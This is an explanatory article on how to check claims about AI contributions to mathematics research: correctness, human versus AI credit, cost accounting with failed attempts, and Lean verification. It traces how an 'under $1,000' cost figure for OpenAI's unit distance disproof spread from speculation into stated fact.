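# Verifying claims about what AI contributed to research, what it cost and how well it performed

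## What these claims say and why they are hard to check

"An AI solved an 80-year-old problem for under $1,000" is a typical example of the claims that now accompany research produced with artificial intelligence. Companies, journalists and commentators attach figures like this to theorems, benchmark scores and scientific findings. The sentence makes four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

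1. *Correctness*: the solution is right.
2. *Contribution*: the AI found it, and people did not do the decisive work.
3. *Cost*: finding it took less than $1,000.
4. *Capability*: a system that can do this has reached a certain level of ability. The sentence leaves this one unspoken, though it is usually why people repeat it.

Experts can check a mathematical proof line by line, so correctness is easier to test in mathematics than in almost any other field. But they can't tell from the proof whether it came from one cheap AI run or ten thousand expensive ones, or whether a mathematician steered the work, because the text would be the same.

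### The unit distance problem

The 80-year-old problem is the planar unit distance problem, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Given n points in the plane, how many pairs of them can lie exactly distance 1 apart? A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more, but the count still grows only just faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n and some fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

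The evidence that the proof is correct is very good. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, presents a shorter version that they had worked through themselves. One of them, Daniel Litt, had checked the original proof at OpenAI's request and wrote that it did not take long to become convinced.

What the AI contributed is harder to establish. In a footnote, Alon and colleagues explain that an internal model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then refined the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. People had therefore already revised the file known as the AI proof, and a reader cannot confirm from it that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot". The AI's share has no obvious unit either. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work in information theory, advises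 against percentages because the number depends on what is counted, such as hours or amount of text. Human and AI contributions can also depend on each other. For example, a person might reformulate the problem, which lets the AI prove an intermediate result, which lets the person finish.

On cost, the text of OpenAI's announcement contains no figure at all.

Informed people drew different conclusions about AI capability from the same proof. OpenAI took it as a sign of abilities that would also be useful in biology, physics and engineering. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist and one of the nine authors, first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. Gowers wrote that one can imagine a computer finding a counterexample without deep insight, by trying lots of things and getting lucky. He did not say that this had happened, and he called the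 result a milestone. One proof could not settle the question, but a larger sample helps. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them. Among the top 300, explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI solutions, compared with a quarter of the human solutions of the past decade. If AI systems had a special talent for lucky counterexamples, their share should have been higher than the human share.

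### Terms

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of one. "Proof" might be one token and "irrationality" three or four. Companies that sell access to a model publish a *price per token*, usually quoted per million tokens. If a run uses 2 million tokens at a published price of $25 per million, its *list-price cost* is $50, which is what a customer would pay. The company's own spending on chips and electricity may be higher or lower. An unreleased model may have no published price.

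*Inference compute* is the computation a trained model uses to work on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Binder counts only inference compute when estimating the cost of AI proofs, reasoning that companies spend billions on training mainly for coding and other commercial work. Including part of the training cost would make the estimate much larger.

An *attempt* is one run of a model on one problem, whether it succeeds or fails. Results vary between attempts. In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the research organisation Epoch AI ran the model GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same, so it solved eight across the two runs. Its score is therefore 13% with one attempt per problem and 17% with two. Companies sometimes choose among attempts before publishing. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026),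 which reports how an internal model did on ten research-level problems, says that some answers were the best of a few attempts, as judged by people.

The *denominator* is the total number of problems or attempts from which the announced successes came. Solving one problem out of ten is a very different achievement from solving one out of a thousand. In Epoch AI's test, the denominator was 48 problems. For the unit distance result, OpenAI said only that it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems". Litt observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

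A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and tools, such as web search or a program that runs its code, during a task. Epoch AI did one run through the ChatGPT web app and another through its own harness. Each run solved two problems that the other missed. The difference could be due to the harness or to chance, and two runs are too few to tell.

*Lean* is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, gives a small example, the theorem that no rational number q satisfies q × q = 2. Friedman writes the statement and then the steps, and Lean underlines in red any step it cannot verify.

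Lean checks a proof's steps against the statement as someone typed it, but not whether that statement is the one mathematicians care about. If "rational number" were changed to "whole number" in Friedman's example, Lean would accept a proof of something trivial under the same name. This matters when an AI writes both the statement and the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes such code as an important signal that still needs some tests if an AI wrote it. In many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody had run those tests systematically. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority until one has studied the proof oneself.

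### Who holds the evidence

The company that ran the model has logs of every prompt, every attempt, the tokens used and the problems the model failed to solve. Outsiders usually see only a manuscript and a blog post, and they often cannot repeat the work because the model is unreleased.

Companies sometimes announce results before there is a manuscript to check. On September 21, 2026, OpenAI stated in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The large release of papers followed on October 6. Between those dates, the advisory group, an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study, published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group had surveyed mathematicians about a case in which OpenAI announced many results without details, and had received over 600 replies.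 It asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use, and to stop treating mathematical results as marketing. It also asked for several things that only a company can supply, including the number of comparable problems that its model had tried and failed to solve.

When OpenAI published ten results in August, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that it had not said how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution, and asked to see the prompts. OpenAI addressed part of this in October. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the papers it released then, along with statistics on the problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model had fully or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. They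 found prompts for only ten of the proofs, which limits what anyone can say about the AI's contribution. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but an outsider would need the prompts for the other results to test that.

### Four grades of provenance

A figure's *provenance* is the path from the published number back to whoever measured or estimated it, including the method they used. Figures about AI research fall into four grades.

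- Measured and documented. Whoever took the measurement also published the conditions. Epoch AI reported how many problems there were, which tools the models had and how the two runs differed. It also disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, so readers can discount the score if they see fit.
- Stated by the company without records. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the August announcement, the company put the tokens needed to find the solutions at "roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates", Sol being a model already on sale. For the October papers it gave the average as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The company is better placed than anyone to know these numbers, and they may well be accurate. Outsiders cannot recompute them without the logs.
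- Estimated by an outsider with a shown method. Leech and colleagues converted the three hours into 1 to 20 million tokens, and those into "very very roughly" $100 to $1,000 per result. Binder arrived at a mean of $110 for nine problems with usable data, and called the estimate highly uncertain because the companies do not release the relevant information.
- Repeated with no traceable origin. Muliarchuk, in *Can AI Solve Math Olympiad Problems for Under $1000?*, puts the total compute cost of the unit distance result at under $1,000. A reader who goes back to OpenAI's announcement will find no such number. The article also credits a formal check in Lean, where the announcement mentions only a check by mathematicians, and its title turns a research problem into an Olympiad one. A figure stays in this grade until someone finds where it came from.

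Even a careful outside estimate can be unreliable if its inputs are weak. The estimates by Binder and by Leech and colleagues are similar, but both had to start from what companies chose to release, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent measurements would be.

Figures also lose their attribution as people repeat them. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* relays a report from Forbes. Its text still attributes the number to OpenAI, but the headline, which is all many people will read, gives it as plain fact and doesn't mention Sol's prices.

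One announcement can contain claims backed by different grades of evidence. For the unit distance result, the proof's correctness is well documented, but only the company's word supports the "one shot" account, and the "under $1,000" in Muliarchuk's article can't be traced to a measurement. People who trust the proof tend to trust the accompanying numbers too, but the proof's correctness isn't evidence for them.

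### Who relies on the figures

Researchers use these numbers to decide which tools are worth paying for. Forecasters use them to estimate when AI will do a kind of work more cheaply than people, and funders and policymakers plan around those forecasts. Few of these people could check a proof in algebraic number theory, and none of them can check a log without access to it.

The best-known warning from mathematicians on the subject is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group of mathematicians, computer scientists and historians published on June 2 and the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration argues that press releases and blog posts endanger proper evaluation when they come without a research paper or comparable disclosure. Such announcements are timed to suit the market and appear before mathematicians have assessed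 the work. Reports then tend to exaggerate the role of the automated tools and undervalue the earlier human work behind them, which distorts the contribution claim. The declaration also objects to using particular mathematical tasks to measure a commercial product's general reasoning, which is the capability claim. It advises policymakers to consult experts rather than rely on press releases, because the industry has a strong commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do. It also asks mathematicians to disclose the tools and computing resources behind their papers.

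Work on the Declaration began long before the unit distance announcement, with a conference in September 2025 and eight months of drafting, although Scientific American presented it as an answer to the fears that followed the announcement. The passage on press releases names no company and gives no count of cases, so it is informed judgment rather than a survey finding. The unit distance announcement fits the passage's description only partly, since OpenAI published the proof and the mathematicians' companion paper along with it but left out the cost and the size of the problem collection.

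Publishing papers is not enough either, according to DeMillo and Lipton (2026). In *The Industrialization of Noise*, they object that posting a result is not the same as submitting it to the process by which mathematicians vet and absorb new work, and that 722 papers at once will overwhelm the few people able to read them. More readers and more time would help in checking correctness but would do little for the cost figures, because a finished proof doesn't show how many runs failed.

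## How the cost of a solved problem is calculated and what it shows

Calculating the cost of a proof found by AI usually starts with counting tokens. Companies charge the most for text the model writes (output), including its reasoning, less for text it reads for the first time (input), and much less again for text it has read recently and kept in a cache. An agent working on a long proof rereads its own notes and files at every step, so cached tokens can make up most of its total.

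Suppose a run reads 1 million new tokens, rereads 10 million from the cache and writes half a million. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) list the prices of the models they tested with h1, their harness for proving theorems in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is listed at $5 per million new tokens read, $0.50 per million reread from the cache and $30 per million written, so the run has a list-price cost of $5 + $5 + $15 = $25. At the prices listed for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, the same token counts would cost 31 cents.

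### Failed attempts and other missing costs

Suppose a company tries a model on 100 open problems, spends $200 on each and solves 10. The *success-only cost* is $200, the amount spent on each successful run. The *cost per solved problem* is $2,000, the total bill of $20,000 divided by the ten solutions. Both numbers are correct, but $200 is the cost of trying a problem, so someone who budgets $2,000 to solve ten problems should expect to solve one.

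Failed runs can cost more than successful ones, because a successful run stops when it finds a proof while a failed one continues to its limit. This widens the gap between the cost of a successful run and the total cost per solved problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave several models one attempt at each of 68 open Erdős problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, for $218 and $247, and its failed attempts continued until the budget ran out.

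Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reported that AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* repeated the figure in similar words. Because "per problem" is ambiguous, a reader could take the figure as an average over all 353 problems or over the nine that were solved. Moalla and colleagues, who compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus, describe the DeepMind measure as conditional on success, so it omits searches that ended without a proof. The DeepMind team cautioned that finding the tractable problems among the 353 had taken significant computation.

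If each of the 353 had cost $300, which is only a guess, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem. The result also depends on what counts as solved. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine formal statements came from seven numbered problems, and the system had unambiguously resolved four of those. With four solved problems instead of nine, the same guess gives about $26,000 each. *QED* (2026), which describes another proof-finding system, also gives costs only for the research projects the system solved, at around $50 to $1,000.

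The token bill also leaves out people's time. According to Aarhus University, its mathematician Gergely Bérczi identified suitable problems for AlphaProof Nexus, validated the system's solutions and co-wrote readable versions of its proofs. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image-editing models, accounts for such work simply by adding the cost of a human check to every attempt. Checking an image takes 20 seconds, which at $50 an hour comes to about 28 cents.

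Proofs take much longer to check. In the invented example, suppose the model produces 40 plausible proofs, of which 10 are right, and a mathematician paid $400 a day needs two days to check each one. Checking then costs $32,000, which is more than the computing cost. Adding this and $4,000 for another two weeks spent choosing the problems raises the cost per solved problem from $2,000 to $5,600.

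*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a large-scale project of this kind, in which AI and then human experts screened 700 conjectures that a database listed as open. The project ended with 13 successes, but some were solutions already in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 conjectures were open. Dividing the project's bill by 13 would therefore mix the cost of solving problems with the cost of finding existing solutions.

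Lean can take over the line-by-line checking, but formalizing the proof adds a cost. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a harness that formalized the target theorems of two papers on Erdős problems, and reports that a commercial Lean agent failed on both papers after tens of hours. If Lean's library lacks a standard result, the model has to rebuild it first, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this can cost more than the argument itself. Someone also has to check the formal statement, as Tsoukalas and colleagues did after each solution.

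Training is the hardest cost to divide up. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and customers then spend $10 billion using it. Spreading the training cost over all that use adds 10 cents to each dollar of tokens, so a $200 run becomes $220. Charging it only to ten theorems would add $100 million to each. The first method makes more sense for a general-purpose model, and the second would be right for a model trained only to prove those ten theorems. List prices may already include part of the training cost, since the company has to earn it back, so adding a share could count that part twice.

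### Repeated attempts

If an attempt fails, one can run the model again. Let c be the cost of an attempt and p the chance that it succeeds. The first attempt always costs c. With probability 1 − p it fails, which puts one back at the start. The expected cost E of getting a solution therefore satisfies E = c + (1 − p)E, and solving for E gives

E = c/p.

With c = $200 and p = 10%, the ratio c/p is $2,000, as in the invented example. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to compare language models. When p is zero, the cost is infinite because no number of attempts will produce a solution.

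The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that p is the same for each. It also requires the p of the particular problem, but people usually know only an average over many problems. Adamczewski and Bloom divided $300 per attempt by a success rate of 3% and got roughly $10,000 per solution. This is a reasonable estimate for someone who tries a whole list like theirs once, but a bad one for any single problem on the list.

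Their further attempts with Astra show this. The model solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. If every problem had a 3% chance of being solved per attempt, the chance of six successes in a row on a given problem would be less than one in a billion. The model solved none of 56 other problems in 172 attempts. In total, the two researchers spent over $220,000 for five solved problems, or about $44,000 each. That figure is rough because the attempts varied in budget and setup, but it is more than four times what the simple formula gave.

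A few failures do not prove that p, the chance of success per attempt, is zero. A problem with a 20% chance per attempt would remain unsolved after three attempts about half the time. A problem that one model cannot solve at a given budget can also be solvable by another model. The web page for Epoch AI's benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, many of them through OpenAI's October release.

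When tasks vary in difficulty, each further round of attempts also solves fewer tasks per attempt. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half of the tasks have a 90% chance of success and the other half have 10%. If each attempt costs c, one attempt at every task solves half of them, at 2c per solved task. Hard tasks make up 90% of those left, so a second attempt at each solves only another 9% of the original tasks, at about 5.6c per solved task. If every task had had a 50% chance, the second round would also have cost 2c per solved task.

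Huang found this pattern in recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 programming tasks. Tasks that the agent completed with one attempt cost about $0.70 each. Allowing a fourth attempt let it complete a few more, at about $10.14 each. The average over all completed tasks was $1.32, so someone relying on the average would badly underestimate the cost of the next solution. The agent started from scratch for each attempt, and an agent that learned from earlier failures could do better.

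Moalla and colleagues report a more extreme case in mathematics. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of 672 competition problems at an average of $9.17 per problem. They then ran eight attempts at each of the remaining two, after the formal statement of one had been corrected. Solving those two added an estimated $5,839 and nearly doubled the average cost per problem for the benchmark.

### Dollars, tokens, hours and chip-hours

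List-price cost is a poor measure of computation because the price includes the company's profit margin or loss, which outsiders usually don't know. Moalla and colleagues would have preferred to count arithmetic operations, but they used dollars because providers of closed models rarely disclose enough to do that. They note that their figures are "not actual expenditure".

| Unit | What it measures | How it can mislead |
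|---|---|---|
| Dollars at list price | What a customer would pay on a given date | Margins are unknown, and prices differ between models and change |
| Tokens | Text read and written | A token takes more computation in a large model than in a small one, and a cached token takes less than a new one |
| Hours | Time from start to finish | Thousands of agents can work through the same hour |
| Chip-hours | Time that chips spent on the task | Chips differ in speed, and outsiders rarely see the count |

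Adamczewski and Bloom metered Astra's spending at Sol's prices, with a limit of $300 per attempt, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. The real prices turned out to be about twice as high, so the attempts that had stopped at the limit had cost $545 to $572. Astra had disproved a third conjecture within the metered limit, but at the real prices this had cost $405, so they removed the disproof from Astra's benchmark score, even though the computation had not changed.

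Models with the same prices may also use different amounts of computation. Moalla and colleagues list the same prices for four successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, 4.5 to 4.8, but customers can't tell from those prices whether the newer versions use more or less computation per token.

Costs also fall quickly. Erol and colleagues found that the lowest expected cost of a correct answer to hard quantitative questions roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. A more recent comparison uses 100 formalized research conjectures with known solutions. A Google DeepMind agent had solved 66 of them with a limit of $100 per problem. h1 matched this with a limit of $25 using Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with less than $9 using Sol. A cost figure without a date and a model name is therefore hard to compare with other figures.

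Chip-hours describe the physical work more directly than a dollar figure does, provided the chip is named, but converting them to dollars requires assuming a rental price. *Beyond the Library* (2026) estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5, a theorem-proving system that used ten days on an NVIDIA H20 chip per problem, cost about $169 per problem, assuming a rent of $0.70 an hour. The same paper assumes $3.00 an hour for a different prover, and at that rate Seed-Prover's 240 chip-hours would cost $720.

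Clock hours are the weakest of the four units. Moalla and colleagues mention that about 10,000 agents exchanged messages over 88 hours in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours. Even for one agent, hours convert only roughly to tokens, which is why Leech and colleagues' estimate spans a twentyfold range.

The most useful record for an outsider is the model's name and a token count split into new input, cached input and output. Anyone can apply a new price list to it, which is how Adamczewski and Bloom corrected their own figures.

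### What a low cost shows about a model

If a run costs $200 and the model is commercially available, other researchers can repeat the run, and a graduate student can afford to try the model on their own problem. A research group could also easily spend ten times as much.

The cost of a solved problem does not show that the problem was hard. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős problems, and Adamczewski write that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. They make an exception for a few, including the unit distance problem.

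A low cost on one run does not predict a low cost on the next. Astra's six disproofs of the same conjecture cost between $47 and $271. If a company published only the $47 figure, it would be accurate, but it would be the lowest of the six.

The cost also depends on the harness and settings. With a limit of $20 per problem, Gemini 3 Flash solved 18 of 100 competition problems in an earlier harness called AxProverBase and 69 in h1. Gemini 3.1 Pro in h1 cost $20.63 per problem at low reasoning effort and $5.34 at high. At high effort it solved more problems and needed far fewer attempts to produce a proof that Lean accepted, which lowered the cost. A cost therefore applies to a combination of model, harness and setting, and attributing it to the model alone may be wrong by a factor of four.

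Success rates at increasing budgets show how much extra spending helps, which a single cost figure can't. On the 100 research conjectures, DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 solved 50 with a limit of about $0.30 per problem and 64 with a limit of $4.89, about sixteen times as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66 with a limit of $25 and 73 with a limit of $150.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explains why such curves flatten. A problem with success chance p per attempt remains unsolved after k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But if a list contains many problems with very small p, then under mild assumptions the unsolved share of the whole list shrinks only like k^(−α), where α is a positive number that depends on how the difficulties are spread. If α is 1/2, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts, and halving it again takes sixteen times the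 original number.

A curve also helps in deciding how to spend a budget. On five Erdős problems, Moalla and colleagues compared one long attempt with three separate ones. The long attempt reached a success rate of 82.5% at an average spend of $138, including failures, while three attempts cost $202 to do at least as well. Counting only the successes, the long attempt would have cost $121. The difference from $138 is small partly because every system in the comparison had solved each of these problems at least once. It would be much larger on a list of mostly unsolvable problems. Every curve ends at the largest budget someone was willing to pay for, so results at higher budgets can only be guessed.

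Some readers will consider this accounting irrelevant, and for the theorem itself it is. Mathematicians can build on a proof whether it took one attempt or ten thousand, and Lean accepts or rejects it regardless of cost. One success also shows that a system can do something at least once, which is why Moalla and colleagues consider single runs sufficient for most of their claims.

But people also cite the theorem as evidence of how well the model will do on the next problem, so the failed attempts matter too. Suppose two models produce the same proof at $200 an attempt, one on its only attempt and the other on its ten-thousandth. The success-only cost is $200 for both, although the second project cost $2 million. Hardly anyone would expect the two models to do equally well on the next problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why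 an AI system's research paper may not contain a real discovery, including selection from many attempts after the fact. Selection can't make a theorem with a machine-checked proof false, but it can make the model look better than it is.

### The comparison with human researchers

People often compare the cost of an AI proof with the cost of a mathematician's time. Erol and colleagues calculate such a baseline by multiplying the time an expert needs for a problem by a suitable hourly rate, assuming that a qualified expert almost always gets the right answer. That assumption is reasonable for the exam-style questions they studied but not for open problems, because experts who try those usually fail. For example, the conjecture that went over budget in Adamczewski and Bloom's test dates from 1931 and had gone unsolved for 95 years.

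Failures therefore have to count on the human side too. Suppose a mathematician whose time costs $150,000 a year proves a theorem after three months. The success-only cost is $37,500. If 19 others each spent three months on the same problem without solving it, the cost per solved problem is $750,000. In the invented example, the AI's cost was $200 counting only successes and $2,000 including failures. The human proof is therefore about 190 times as expensive when only successes count, and 375 times as expensive when failures count on both sides. Including failures only for the AI lowers the ratio to about 19, while including them only for the humans raises it to 3,750, and a press release could report either ratio using only accurate figures.

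A cost comparison that includes a share of the model's training should also include a share of the mathematician's education. The human and AI costs are also hard to separate, because the AI uses the results of human work. Failed human attempts often leave partial results and methods in the literature, and the agent in Adamczewski and Bloom's test could search 476,000 mathematics papers.

A mathematician who solves a problem normally writes a paper that explains the idea and how it fits with earlier work, whereas Astra delivered Lean code. Bloom then wrote informal explanations of its five solutions, which he and Adamczewski describe as placeholders until human experts prepare a full account. They suggest that $10,000 may be a modest price for resolving an important open problem. It may well be, but that sum covers only the model's attempts, not Bloom's work choosing the problems, reviewing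 formal statements and explaining the results. The DeepMind team behind AlphaProof Nexus was more guarded and wrote that it did not intend its dollar figures to compare AI with human mathematical labor.

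## Two cost figures traced to their origin

Cost figures often change as people repeat them, and two recent ones can be traced. The first is the "under $1,000" quoted for the unit distance disproof of May 2026, which came from a source other than OpenAI. The second is the $2,000 quoted for the ten results that OpenAI published in August. OpenAI stated that figure itself, but readers understood its sentence in different ways.

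### "Under $1,000" for the unit distance disproof

OpenAI's announcement doesn't name the model or give a cost, running time or token count. OpenAI wrote that, after verifying the proof, it studied how often its models solved the problem with varying amounts of test-time compute (also called inference compute). Those were reruns of a problem that OpenAI already knew its model could solve, so they can show how the success rate depends on compute, but not what the original run cost.

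The companion paper by Alon and colleagues gives no cost figure either. The closest it comes is a remark by Gowers, who expects AI to solve many more hard problems soon, assuming that models keep getting more efficient. Otherwise, he writes, solving lots of problems "might be too expensive". He gives no number and may not have known one.

The $1,000 appears in Latent Space's *[AINews] OpenAI GPT-next disproves 80 year old Erdős planar unit distance problem* (2026), an issue of a newsletter about AI. The headline continues "for under $1000" without a hedge, but the text describes the result as "speculated to be GPT 5.6 running for <32 hours or <$1000". "Speculated" most naturally applies to the model, the time and the cost. The sentence doesn't identify who was speculating.

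The figure most likely comes from a rough estimate by an online commentator, depue, whose upper limits were also 32 hours and $1,000. The newsletter's text doesn't credit depue, so this link is an inference from the matching numbers. If it is correct, the figure is an outsider's estimate, not a measurement.

The estimate started from the abridged version of the model's reasoning that OpenAI had published, which is about 125 pages long and contains 111,145 tokens. Multiplying by 3 to 20, to allow for what the abridgement leaves out, gives 0.33 to 2.2 million tokens. The unreleased model had no price, so the estimate has to use the price of a model already on sale. OpenAI's page *GPT-5.5 Pro* lists $180 per million output tokens for that model. At that price, the reasoning would cost $60 to $400, or $120 to $800 if the new model's tokens cost twice as much.

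Nine days after the announcement, Rybin did a similar calculation in *On LLM Math Capabilities* (2026), as an exercise for mathematicians, and got a lower number. Rybin took 120 pages of summary, assumed that the full reasoning was 20 times as long, and estimated that the resulting 2,400 pages contained no more than 1 to 2 million tokens. The highest raw cost Rybin knew of for running a model was $50 per million tokens, which gives a total of at most $100. Rybin also tried a price of $270 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro and got $540. Using the price of $180 on OpenAI's page would have given $360.

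Both calculations multiply a guessed length by a guessed price, and the result changes in proportion to each. The table shows the cost for several combinations.

| Length of the full reasoning | At $50 per million tokens | At $180 | At $270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 million tokens (3 times the summary) | $17 | $60 | $90 |
| 2.2 million (20 times) | $110 | $400 | $600 |
| 5.8 million (52 times) | $290 | $1,040 | $1,560 |
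| 11 million (100 times) | $560 | $2,000 | $3,000 |

A model would write the 5.8 million tokens in 32 hours at 50 tokens a second, which Rybin calls a typical speed. At GPT-5.5 Pro's listed price, they would cost almost exactly $1,000, so the newsletter's limits on hours and dollars agree closely. But that agreement is only arithmetic and doesn't show that the run took 32 hours.

Outsiders have little evidence for choosing a row. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that external experts had seen only an edited version of the model's train of thought, not its original output. In the companion paper, Gowers raised the possibility that a lot of additional thinking went into each step of the published reasoning. If so, a multiplier of 20 could be much too small.

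There may also have been more than one line of reasoning. Rybin believes products like GPT-5.5 Pro run roughly 5 to 100 copies of a model side by side and combine their best ideas. If OpenAI's internal model worked like this, the published summary might describe only one copy, and Rybin's $100 would become $500 to $10,000.

The closest thing to a statement from inside OpenAI is an interview with its researcher Noam Brown in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), a podcast episode from late June. Brown called the budget for the disproof "dirt cheap" but gave no amount. He gave a rough range of $1,000 to $100,000 for a different case, in which GPT-5.5 finds the same disproof using a general-purpose harness that has it list many strategies and investigate each one. This is expensive because nobody would know in advance which strategy works, so the cost would include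 all the failed attempts.

Brown also guessed that the cost of this disproof falls by a factor of 10 to 100 with each new model. If the internal model was one release ahead of GPT-5.5, dividing the low end of his range by 100 and the high end by 10 gives a cost between $10 and $10,000. "Under $1,000" fits within this range, but so does a cost several times higher. The newsletter's figure can't have come from Brown's $1,000, because the interview took place a month after the newsletter.

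Together, these estimates make it plausible that the run that found the disproof cost less than $1,000 at list prices. They don't include the cost of running the model on the other Erdős problems that OpenAI gave it. Brown recalled that the team "ran it through some problems" and that this one worked. Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor to the companion paper, warned that the result doesn't show all the times that AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

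### How later pages repeated the figure

PulseAugur's *OpenAI model disproves 80-year-old math problem for under $1000* is a summary that a small Gemini model wrote from the newsletter alone. It still describes the OpenAI model's identity as "speculated", but presents as fact that the model "achieved the result for under $1000". The mistake is easy to make because the newsletter's sentence puts "speculated" next to the model's name and the cost at the end.

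A Russian-language summary with the same title as the newsletter also keeps the doubt about the model, but it says OpenAI reported that its model had taken less than 32 hours and cost less than $1,000. OpenAI had reported neither figure. The summary also changes the newsletter's "or" to "and", which makes two ways of expressing one guess look like two separate facts.

AI Productivity's *GPT-Next Solves an 80-Year-Old Math Problem for Less Than $1,000* calls the figure "the compute bill" that the model "reportedly ran up". "Reportedly" is a fair hedge, and the article credits Latent Space with reporting the result. But "compute bill" suggests an amount that OpenAI paid to run its chips, while depue and Rybin had estimated a number of tokens and multiplied it by a price. The article then builds on the figure by comparing it, under the heading "The Cost Is the Real Story", with the price of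 an annual software subscription, and later suggests that the economics of AI-assisted research could shift considerably within a few years.

By June 5 the number had reached an energy-policy institute, EPRINC. *LLM Solves 80 Year Old Math Problem* (2026), an EPRINC chart of the week, puts the effort at "approximately 32 hours of compute at a cost of roughly $1,000" and gives no source. "Less than $1,000" is compatible with $60, but "roughly $1,000" isn't, so an upper limit has become an estimate. EPRINC then argues for a reliable electricity grid because there is now "a direct conversion between electricity and technological breakthroughs". That argument hardly depends on whether one proof cost $60 or $1,000, but a policymaker might well remember the number and use it elsewhere.

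Muliarchuk's article describes the newsletter as "citing internal OpenAI communications", which would reasonably lead a reader to think that someone at OpenAI had leaked the cost figure. But the newsletter's sentence about the cost cites no such communications and is openly presented as speculation. Muliarchuk also dates the model's release to the first quarter of 2026, although OpenAI was still calling it an internal model in May. He concludes that infrastructure costs no longer hold back developers who want to build research tools.

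These pages add almost no evidence to the original sentence, although someone who searches for the cost of the disproof will find all of them and may take their agreement as confirmation. PulseAugur, AI Productivity and Muliarchuk all name the newsletter as a source, and the Russian page summarizes it. EPRINC doesn't name a source, but 32 hours and $1,000 are an unusual pair of figures, so it probably got them from the newsletter or from a page that copied it.

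### Whether the proof had been checked in Lean

Some pages also claimed that a computer had checked the disproof in Lean. In the week of the announcement, Particle News published a summary stating that experts had reviewed the proof and that it was "formally verified in Lean". Muliarchuk made the same claim. AI Productivity wrote that it was not yet clear whether the proof had passed an automated check.

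OpenAI had claimed only that external mathematicians checked the proof. Brown has said that the model did not use Lean, and Latent Space contrasted the model with systems built around Lean, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. But Brown was describing how the model found the proof, so other people could still have translated it into Lean afterwards.

The companion paper, released with the announcement, is better evidence. Its contributors describe how they read and checked the argument, and none mentions a Lean version. One of them, Victor Wang, writes that the argument was short enough to make verification relatively smooth, and that it will be interesting to see how formalization progresses alongside AI. The second remark would be odd if he had known of a finished formal proof.

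Formal proofs now exist. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* describes how the company used its own AI system to formalize the disproof in Lean 4. plby's public code repository, *Erdos90*, contains another formal proof and a version submitted to a Lean benchmark. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison sets the theorem as a benchmark problem and credits the construction to OpenAI. All of this work started from a result OpenAI had already announced.

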